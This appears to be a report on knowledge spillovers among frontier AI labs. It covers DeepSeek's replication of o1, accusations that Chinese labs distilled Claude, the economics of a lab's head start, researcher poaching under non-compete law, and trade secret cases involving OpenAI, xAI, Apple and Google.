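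OpenAI kept the training algorithm, the data and the model's size secret. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but showed users only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and roughly what it was. Reuters had also given them some warning in November 2023, when it reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project.

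DeepSeek showed a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's release, it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing its training. R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics contest, where o1 scored 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

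The paper explained much of what OpenAI had left out. DeepSeek started with its existing V3 model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the right format, without showing it any worked examples. The model's score on the mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek began with a small set of clearer examples before the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also described its failed attempts to reward each step of the reasoning separately and to search through possible solutions the way game-playing programs do.

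OpenAI's announcement probably sped DeepSeek up. But in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. This looks like an example of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge because of its own earlier research. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning, though it accepted that the web pages used to train V3 probably included some text written by AI.

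Four months may also overstate the time a well-funded lab needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. It also describes a similar, older case. When DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90%. The team published on the same day that DeepMind released the details.

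Knowledge then also flowed the other way, because American labs could read the R1 paper. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $6 million helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The $6 million covered V3's final training run but not earlier experiments.

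### Distillation and the accusations

Three Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to transfer what several large models had learned into one, according to Quanta Magazine. For example, a large model might assign a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog, a 9% chance of showing a wolf and almost no chance of showing a car. A small model trained on these probabilities learns that dogs look like wolves, which it would not learn from the label "dog" alone. Chatbot customers usually see only finished answers, not these probabilities, so Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, uses "distillation" more loosely to mean prompting one model to produce training data for another.

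Distillation works, within limits. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models from Alibaba. The largest of those in Epoch AI's comparison scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%, but the smallest scored only 28.9%. Epoch adds that good performance on benchmarks may not carry over to other work, and that a lab probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

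Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledges, but Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude without permission. In the same statement, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, according to figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so DeepSeek's share was tiny.

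In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, with much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals from its report:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
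| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and thought they came from Kimi.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model improved, because some may have served customers or helped staff with ordinary programming. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese firms, according to Toner. DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs and found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to a disclosure quoted in Just Security, apparently from OpenAI.

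On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in an alert that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

Several leading Chinese labs reject the idea that they owe their progress to distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the state-run Global Times in June, when Anthropic first accused it. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian is right that the technique is common, but this does not address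 the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Whether distillation also breaks trade secret law is a separate question.

### Why the lag is short

If distillation explained most of China's progress, American labs could widen their lead by guarding their models better. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used computing power to estimate distillation's effect, according to ChinaTalk. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

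That would leave a lag of 6.5 months, very close to the seven that Epoch AI observes. Either papers, staff moves and rumours contribute almost nothing, which is hard to believe, or one of the estimates is off. The 13-month figure assumes that each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, and a modest error in that assumption would change the answer a lot. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation helps but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

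Each possible cause of a short lag should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shared methods | Rivals catch up soon after a lab publishes, and more slowly when it keeps a method secret |
| Parallel discovery | A rival's dated records show work on the idea before any news of it |
| Similar hardware | Labs with equal computing power stay level whatever they publish |
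| Distillation | Rivals gain most in the skills they collected data on, and only once the leader's model is on sale |
| Staff movement | A technique turns up at a lab soon after someone who knew it arrives |

The evidence on why rivals catch up quickly is mixed. OpenAI published little about o1's training, yet rivals followed within months, so shared methods cannot explain everything. DeepSeek's earlier algorithm is evidence of some parallel discovery. The leading American labs are within weeks of one another and all have enormous computing power, which fits the hardware explanation, but they also hire one another's staff, which could spread methods between them.

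The coding results are mixed evidence on whether distillation helps labs catch up. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs copied most in coding and are closest to the frontier there. But on CAISI's private programming test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 78% for GPT-5.5, a much larger gap than on the public test. Perhaps copying helped mainly with familiar kinds of tasks, or perhaps Z.ai tuned its model to public tests without much help from Claude.

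A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind. But the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, so a wider gap would not show which measure had worked.

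Researchers could partly separate the effects of distillation and hardware by comparing companies, much as Bloom and colleagues used tax credits that only some firms received. A lab that lost access to Claude but kept its chips should fall behind if distillation mattered most, and one that lost chips but had never relied on Claude should fall behind if hardware did. The comparison would be weak, because there are only half a dozen labs and no public record of what each one lost. An experiment would help more. For example, a university could train the same small model with and without another model's outputs, then test both versions on private benchmarks.

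Delaying a release could also help American labs learn how rivals catch up. If they held a model back for six more months, rivals that rely on distilling it would have to wait, while those that discover the same methods independently or learn them from departing staff would be largely unaffected.

### What a head start is worth

Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion in August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, it would sell more than $32.5 billion in six months, or about $5.4 billion a month, which is consistent with its third-quarter sales of $17 billion. The cost of a current frontier training run is not public, but in 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

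If the run costs $1 billion, six months of sales would cover it more than 30 times over. But the lab would have sold a lot even without a lead, and serving customers costs money. This estimate assumes that half of each extra dollar of sales is left after that cost. The lab also has to pay for the experiments behind the run, which use most of the labs' computing budget, according to Epoch. The second row assumes that the run and its experiments cost $10 billion in total.

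| Cost to recover | Extra sales needed | Share of six months' sales | Share of twelve months' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 6% | 3% |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | 62% | 31% |

A lab could easily recover the cost of a single training run with either a six-month or a twelve-month lead, but the cost of the whole programme is harder to recover. If a third of the lab's sales depended on being ahead, a twelve-month lead would just about pay for the programme and a six-month lead would pay for only about half of it. The true share is unknown. Anthropic's dependence on its newest models shows that customers move to better models quickly, but many would have moved from an old Claude to a new one whether or not Anthropic was ahead.

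The leading American labs seem to have a six-month lead over open and Chinese developers, but not over their closest rivals. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Being behind may explain some of that difference, but these companies also give away many of their models and are short of chips.

If a third of the lab's sales depends on its lead, each month of that lead is worth about $900 million after subtracting the cost of serving customers. A leak that let a rival catch up one month sooner would then cost the lab nearly as much as a $1 billion training run.

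## Hiring as a channel for knowledge

A month's lead may be worth $900 million to a leading lab. If catching up a month sooner were worth even a tenth of that to a rival, the rival could afford to pay $90 million to a researcher who made it possible.

Besides the failed experiments that papers leave out, a researcher hired from another lab may know which training data their old team threw away and what it would change in its next model, according to 이 in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, an article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. A recruiter quoted there thinks only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can both develop a large general-purpose model and put it into service.

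A lab that hires a researcher gets a skilled worker and some of what the researcher's previous employer paid to find out. The lab pays the researcher for both, and the previous employer usually gets nothing.

### Paying people who can leave with what they know

The economists Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan modelled this problem in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel* (1983). In their model, an employer hires a scientist for a project. If the project succeeds, the scientist can stay, or take the result to a rival or a new company. Both sides foresee this, so their contract can set a starting salary and a later payment that depends on the result.

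Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million elsewhere during a project with a one-in-ten chance of success. A success would be worth $5 million to a rival, and losing sole use of it would cost the employer $15 million. If the project succeeds, the employer will therefore pay the $5 million it takes to keep the researcher. That prospect is worth $500,000 on average, so the researcher accepts a salary of $500,000 instead of $1 million. The project costs the employer $1 million on average, the same as if nobody could leave, so the researcher's ability to leave gives it no reason to do less research.

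If the rival sells to different customers, so that it would gain $8 million and the employer would lose only $3 million, the employer lets the researcher go. The employer still benefits, because the researcher accepted a salary of only $200,000 in the expectation of gaining $800,000 from the move. In this model, scientists leave only when the move raises the combined profits of the two firms.

Two companies that sell to the same customers usually earn less in total when both have a discovery than when only one has it. The model therefore predicts few moves between close rivals, yet AI researchers often move between labs that compete directly. The two-step race with a $32 million prize suggests one reason. In that race, the leader's first step is worth $8.0 million to the follower, while losing sole use of it costs the leader $7.8 million, so the follower can narrowly outbid the leader for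 a researcher who knows it. Labs may also misjudge what a researcher knows, and people change jobs for reasons other than money.

The bargain fails when the knowledge is worth far more than the salary. If a rival would pay $50 million for the result and losing it would cost the employer even more, the researcher expects $5 million on average, so the starting salary would have to be minus $4 million, which no one would accept. Even with no salary, the project costs the lab $5 million on average instead of $1 million, so the lab will drop some projects it would otherwise have funded.

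Many technology companies make the later payment in shares, which employees earn over several years. Shares are a crude version of Pakes and Nitzan's contract, because their value depends on the whole company and very little on what one researcher found.

### What happens when the law lets people leave

Employers outside California have often used non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. About 38% of American workers have signed one at some point. California courts do not enforce them.

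Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helps explain why people changed jobs more freely in Silicon Valley than in the technology district along Route 128 in Massachusetts, where courts did enforce them. Each company would like to keep its own staff and hire from the others, but California's rule stops all of them from using these agreements to keep people, and Gilson thought the whole district gained from the knowledge that moved around. Others credit a more open business culture in California, but the San Francisco Fed points out that this leaves the culture itself unexplained, since firms everywhere dislike losing good people to competitors.

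Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry and found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Men in California's other computer clusters moved about as often, which suggests that state law plays a role. But Californians in other industries moved no more than people elsewhere, although the same law covered them, so the law seems to matter mainly where workers already have strong reasons to move.

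Michigan provides a better test because the state changed its rule by accident, when a 1985 antitrust law also repealed an old ban on enforcing non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors as they changed employers. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change jobs, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce the agreements. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow specialities, and training frontier AI models is a very narrow speciality.

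Some Michigan workers avoided the restriction by leaving their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) finds that the state's technical professionals became more likely to switch industries, and that those who switched earned less, presumably because they could no longer use much of what they knew. Other inventors moved to states that do not enforce non-competes.

An employer that expects workers to leave has less reason to train them. Fallick and colleagues described how job-hopping moves talent to the firms with the best innovations but weakens the incentive to invest in new knowledge. Evan Starr (2019) estimated that workers in states with average enforcement of non-competes received about 14% more training than they would with no enforcement.

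The faster spread of knowledge seems to outweigh this loss, at least for invention. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that when US states made non-competes easier to enforce, patenting fell by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Balan (2021), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the research and concluded that a ban on non-competes was unlikely to do major economic damage. But these findings are averages over ordinary firms. A lab whose researchers attract offers of tens of millions of dollars cannot recover much of the cost of departures through lower starting pay, as ordinary firms can in Pakes and Nitzan's account.

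### Meta's summer and the team-hiring deals

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began personally contacting researchers to staff a new Meta lab. On 12 June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang joined Meta to run the lab. By the end of the month at least eight OpenAI researchers had agreed to join, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on the o1 reasoning model.

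Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People at Meta called that exaggerated, and one recruit denied receiving such a bonus. In July Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation models team, more than $200 million over several years. Pang accepted, and several colleagues followed him from a core team of only 50 to 60 people.

OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, told staff it felt as though burglars had been in the house. The company made counter-offers and adjusted its pay. OODA Loop reports that Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic staff because it would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta had not approached.

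A company can also hire a start-up's founders and best researchers through a deal in which it pays to license the start-up's technology and leaves the start-up independent. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024 for about $650 million. Google did the same with Character.AI that August, paying about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive.

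Such a deal resembles the sale of a partial result in Grossman and Shapiro's race, because the company that paid for the research gets a fee. The licence also protects the buyer from a lawsuit over what the new staff know. Critics suspect that buyers structure deals this way to avoid merger review, though Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it. Staff who stay behind may own shares in a company that has lost the people who made it valuable.

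Google had made a simpler purchase of this kind in 2013, when it bought DNNresearch, which had no product and consisted of Geoffrey Hinton and two students. According to 이's *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, bids had reached $44 million when Hinton stopped the auction.

### A year of paid leave

Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using non-competes of six months for some staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, who stayed on the payroll during that time.

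If the monthly value of a secret halves every two months, as in the example about delayed publication, making a researcher wait six months before joining a competitor protects seven-eighths of the secret's value, and a year's wait protects 98%. For a researcher paid $2 million a year, the six-month wait costs the lab $1 million, which is a small sum if the secret is worth tens of millions. The researcher may lose more by falling half a year behind the field. DeepMind's researchers in California can start at a competitor the day after they leave.

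### Who gains researchers and who loses them

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the best recent figures. They come from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Company | People hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of DeepMind's recent leavers who went there |
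|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in 2023, so its position has clearly worsened. The comparison between companies is less informative than it looks, because a fast-growing company has a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal. If 10% of the staff left both Anthropic and DeepMind every year, then at the growth rates in the table Anthropic would hire 16 people for each one who left, and DeepMind fewer than four.

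Older figures show a similar pattern. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But these hires joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures largely predate the bidding of 2025.

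Several famous researchers moved in 2026. In June Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, less than two years after Google paid to get him back. A day later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him. In July Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, citing exhaustion. Two days later, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), reports said she would lead OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself. In August DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to found a company.

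Three senior staff left Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, in two weeks, and the head of product, Cat Wu, went to OpenAI, according to 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

Shares are the main way Anthropic keeps its staff. It spent $1.7 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, or over $107,000 per person per month, and roughly two-thirds of that was in shares, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. Employees are discouraged from leaving because they would lose the shares they have not yet earned, but they can keep those they have earned, which became much easier to sell when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. About 5,100 employees held shares worth over $1 million, according to an estimate in HotNews' *Ziua în care aproape toți cei 5.300 de angajați de la Anthropic*. It is too early to tell whether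 many will now leave.

### What hiring does to the race

Hiring is often assumed to narrow the gap between labs. *AI Spillover is Different* provides evidence that AI workers carry useful knowledge between ordinary firms. It is reasonable to infer that they also do so between frontier labs, but no public record shows a particular training method moving from one such lab to another through a particular person.

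Meta's hiring spree is the nearest thing to a test of how much hiring can help a lab catch up. A year and a half later, Meta is still not one of the three leading labs, though it might be further behind without its recruits. Some of what Bansal knew about reasoning models was no longer secret when he moved, because DeepSeek had published its own method five months earlier.

Hiring can also widen a lead. Many of the prominent moves of 2026 were from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lab that is doing well can offer shares that people expect to rise. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild version of this pattern in employment records from 2010 to 2022. An American firm that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect slightly more than twice as many new hires. The top tenth of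 firms took 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But 27% of the American firms most central to the AI talent network lost that status each year, compared with under 10% in other kinds of work. The data cover many kinds of companies, including banks and Walmart, and end before the labs' bidding war.

The rise in pay is well documented, but there is little sign that it has reduced research at the richest labs. Anthropic's staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 and about 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Smaller labs probably suffer more. Thinking Machines, for example, lost four co-founders within a year. High pay could slow the race if it keeps new competitors out, as having fewer labs does in Gan's model, but nobody has measured this.

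Hiring can also turn public knowledge into private knowledge, so competitors may lose what the hiring company gains. A study of 42,000 AI researchers, described by 이, found that academics who moved fully into industry published 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who stayed, and filed many more patents.

A lab that fears losing people has a reason to divide its secrets among them. If one researcher knows a whole method and has a 20% chance of accepting a rival's offer, the rival has a 20% chance of getting the method. If four researchers each know a quarter of it and decide independently, the chance that all four accept is 0.16%. The protection is much weaker if colleagues leave together, as Jumper's and Pang's did.

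Dividing knowledge among employees also slows the work. Zuckerberg wanted Meta's new lab to be the smallest group able to hold the whole system in their heads. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, including o1, mainly because it feared spying. It is a guess that labs restrict information specifically to make poaching harder.

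Safety knowledge could also spread through hiring. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling much more capable AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024. Whether such moves make the new employer's models safer is conjecture. If they do, hiring would help more than most spillovers, because better safety research reduces the danger in Gan's model.

Some safety researchers have left their labs without joining a competitor, as far as anyone has reported. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists six people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in the autumn of 2026, including David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for OpenAI's major models. If they stay out of the industry, the labs lose what they knew about testing dangerous models without any rival gaining it.

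## What trade secret law says about leaked and rumoured progress

Trade secret law lets researchers who change labs use their experience but not the old lab's trade secrets. It also covers leaked documents and insider tips. A lab may benefit from a rival's research unless it knew or should have known that someone obtained the knowledge improperly or broke a duty to keep it secret.

The US Congress made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in 1996. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also let owners sue in federal court, according to the notes in the copy of the statute held by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The European Union set common rules for its members the same year in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

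### The legal test

Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret. Its value must come from the fact that other people who could profit from it don't know it and couldn't easily find it out by proper means. Until 2016, the test was whether the general public knew it or could easily find it out. Now a training method that every leading lab uses is not a secret, even if nobody outside the labs has heard of it.

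The European definition is similar, but refers to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It also covers the precise way known parts are combined, so a lab's recipe could be secret even if every technique in it has been published.

The owner must also take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Neither definition lists these steps, but for an AI lab they would probably include confidentiality agreements and restricted access to code. A lab that tolerates the boasting that Field and colleagues' interviewees described may struggle to show that it guarded its results.

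Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic spying, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. The directive adds any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which is vaguer.

A lab that uses a secret it got second-hand is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from a thief or from someone with a duty to keep it. It therefore cannot protect itself by not asking where a file came from. A lab that received the secret innocently can become liable later, for instance when the owner writes to it about the breach. In suitable cases, the directive lets courts order such a lab to pay compensation, up to what a licence would have cost, instead of making it stop using the secret.

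Independent discovery is lawful under both US and European rules. So is studying or testing a product that is sold publicly, although in Europe a contract can forbid this. The European exception could matter for distillation, which labs restrict in their terms of service. In the United States, a company that opened fake accounts to get around those terms might be committing misrepresentation.

Both sets of rules protect some whistleblowers. American law gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing in order to serve the public interest.

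### Five cases

The table applies the test to five ways a lab might learn about a rival's progress. The entries are judgements about typical facts, and a contract or an unusual detail could change them.

| What reaches the lab | Is it a secret? | Is the lab liable for using it? | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public rumour that a rival has succeeded | Not once it is public | Very unlikely | Mostly clear |
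| A private tip naming the method | Often | Yes, if it should have known that the source owed a duty of secrecy | Clear, but breaches are hard to prove |
| A document from a rival's employee | Usually | Yes, if it knew or should have known of the breach | Clear |
| A new hire's general skill | No | No | Clear, except where skill shades into specific knowledge |
| A customer's drafts, held by a model provider | Depends on their value and how the customer guarded them | Depends on the contract and on who used them | Largely untested |

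Suppose social media posts claim that a rival has solved a famous problem. Anyone in the field can read them, and a reader has little reason to suspect any particular person of a breach. Other labs can therefore start work on the problem, although the insider who began the rumour may be liable. Under the directive, courts also should not enforce an order over information that became public through no fault of the defendant.

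The law is less clear when an insider privately tells one competitor that the lab has succeeded, without saying how. The definitions do not require a secret to describe a method. The news can have economic value because it can make an attempt worthwhile for the competitor, as in the earlier rumour example. If the lab had also guarded the fact of its success, that fact would seem to qualify as a trade secret.

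A court might still hesitate, because it would have to decide whether starting work on a well-known problem counts as using the secret and, if so, what remedy to order. It could hardly forbid a company to work on a problem that everyone else may work on. None of the AI rulings described below decides the question.

A tip that names the method is easier to judge. If a friend at a rival lab says that its model improved because the team trained it much longer on the same data, the recipient can guess that the friend signed a confidentiality agreement. Papers may have discussed longer training, but the fact that it worked on this problem can still be secret. A lab that was already trying the method may continue, since its own work is lawful, but it will need dated records to show that it didn't get the idea from the tip.

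The law is clearest about documents. A lab that knowingly acquires a rival's stolen training code is liable even if it never uses the code, and it may also be committing a crime. Liability is harder to decide when a new employee keeps a former employer's files but the new employer never sees them, as xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI showed.

The directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills they gained honestly at work. Under American law, a court can't protect a secret by barring someone from taking a job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence that the person threatens to misuse the secret, "not merely on the information the person knows". The court also can't override state laws that protect people's right to work, such as California's rule against non-compete agreements.

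Researchers can break trade secret law by using what they remember from a former employer, because a secret need not be written down. Knowing how to rescue a failing training run is a skill, but the exact settings of the former employer's last run are probably a secret. Knowledge of which experiments failed falls between the two. It can save a new employer a lot of money, but a court could hardly order a researcher to try something they expect to fail.

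In the last case, a customer uploads unpublished work to a chatbot run by a competitor. The competitor got the drafts lawfully, so any claim depends on whether it had a duty to limit what it did with them. A contract that promises not to read or train on customers' data creates such a duty. If the terms allow training, the competitor can argue that the customer consented, and perhaps that the customer did not guard the secret.

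An American owner can sue in federal court only over a secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, so academic work such as a partial mathematical proof may not qualify. The directive may suit academics better, because it treats harm to someone's "scientific and technical potential" as a sign of commercial value. The Navier–Stokes dispute, which involves a mathematician's use of OpenAI's coding tool, is a similar case.

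A model might also learn from the drafts during training without any employee reading them. The legal test is what a person knew or had reason to know when using a secret, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a training run over millions of documents.

### xAI against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that it had poached employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) denied encouraging anyone improperly and said that it had recruited lawfully.

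Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She based the ruling on the difference between what former xAI employees had allegedly done and what OpenAI had done. According to Courthouse News, two had kept work chats on their personal devices after leaving, and one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. Lin wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but it had sued only OpenAI.

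xAI tried again, arguing that OpenAI had induced a job candidate to reveal secrets. Lin dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June and did not allow another. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the order, which describes asking candidates about earlier work as "a routine part of the hiring process". Without more, it did not suggest that OpenAI had sought anything confidential.

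A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. Lin therefore did not decide whether any xAI secret had reached OpenAI, and no jury heard evidence about OpenAI's models. Her rulings suggest that a lab will usually not be liable just because its new hires misbehaved before they arrived.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what the employees took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis from an American law firm, calls this perhaps the harder problem. A stolen customer list leaves traces, such as calls to the people on it, but the effect of a training technique is spread across a model's parameters and would look the same if a rival had discovered the technique itself. A plaintiff would probably need the defendant's experiment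 logs and internal messages, which plaintiffs can usually demand only after a judge has let the case go ahead.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit of July 2026 concerns consumer devices, but it has gone further than xAI's. Apple accuses OpenAI, its hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer of conspiring to get confidential information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple employees. Forlini (2026) reports in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* that the claims include stolen laptops and moles. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

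At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues and agreed to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence. The judge can enforce the promise, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Neither his remark nor the promise is a finding that OpenAI took anything.

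Hours earlier, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it has policies against using former employers' confidential information.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he took confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to build a start-up in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

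Theft of trade secrets requires that the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner, and intends or knows that the theft will harm the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stand. He found no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

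Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The case shows that prosecutors can win when an employee copies documents. It is little guide to cases involving tips or memories, which leave far less evidence.

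### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and the company fired him. Prosecutors say he planted the device about two days before OpenAI found it. OpenAI says he planned to install others, but it has no indication he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

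Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an attempted theft of sensitive communications, but the charge is not trade secret theft or espionage. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that anything said in the room was a trade secret.

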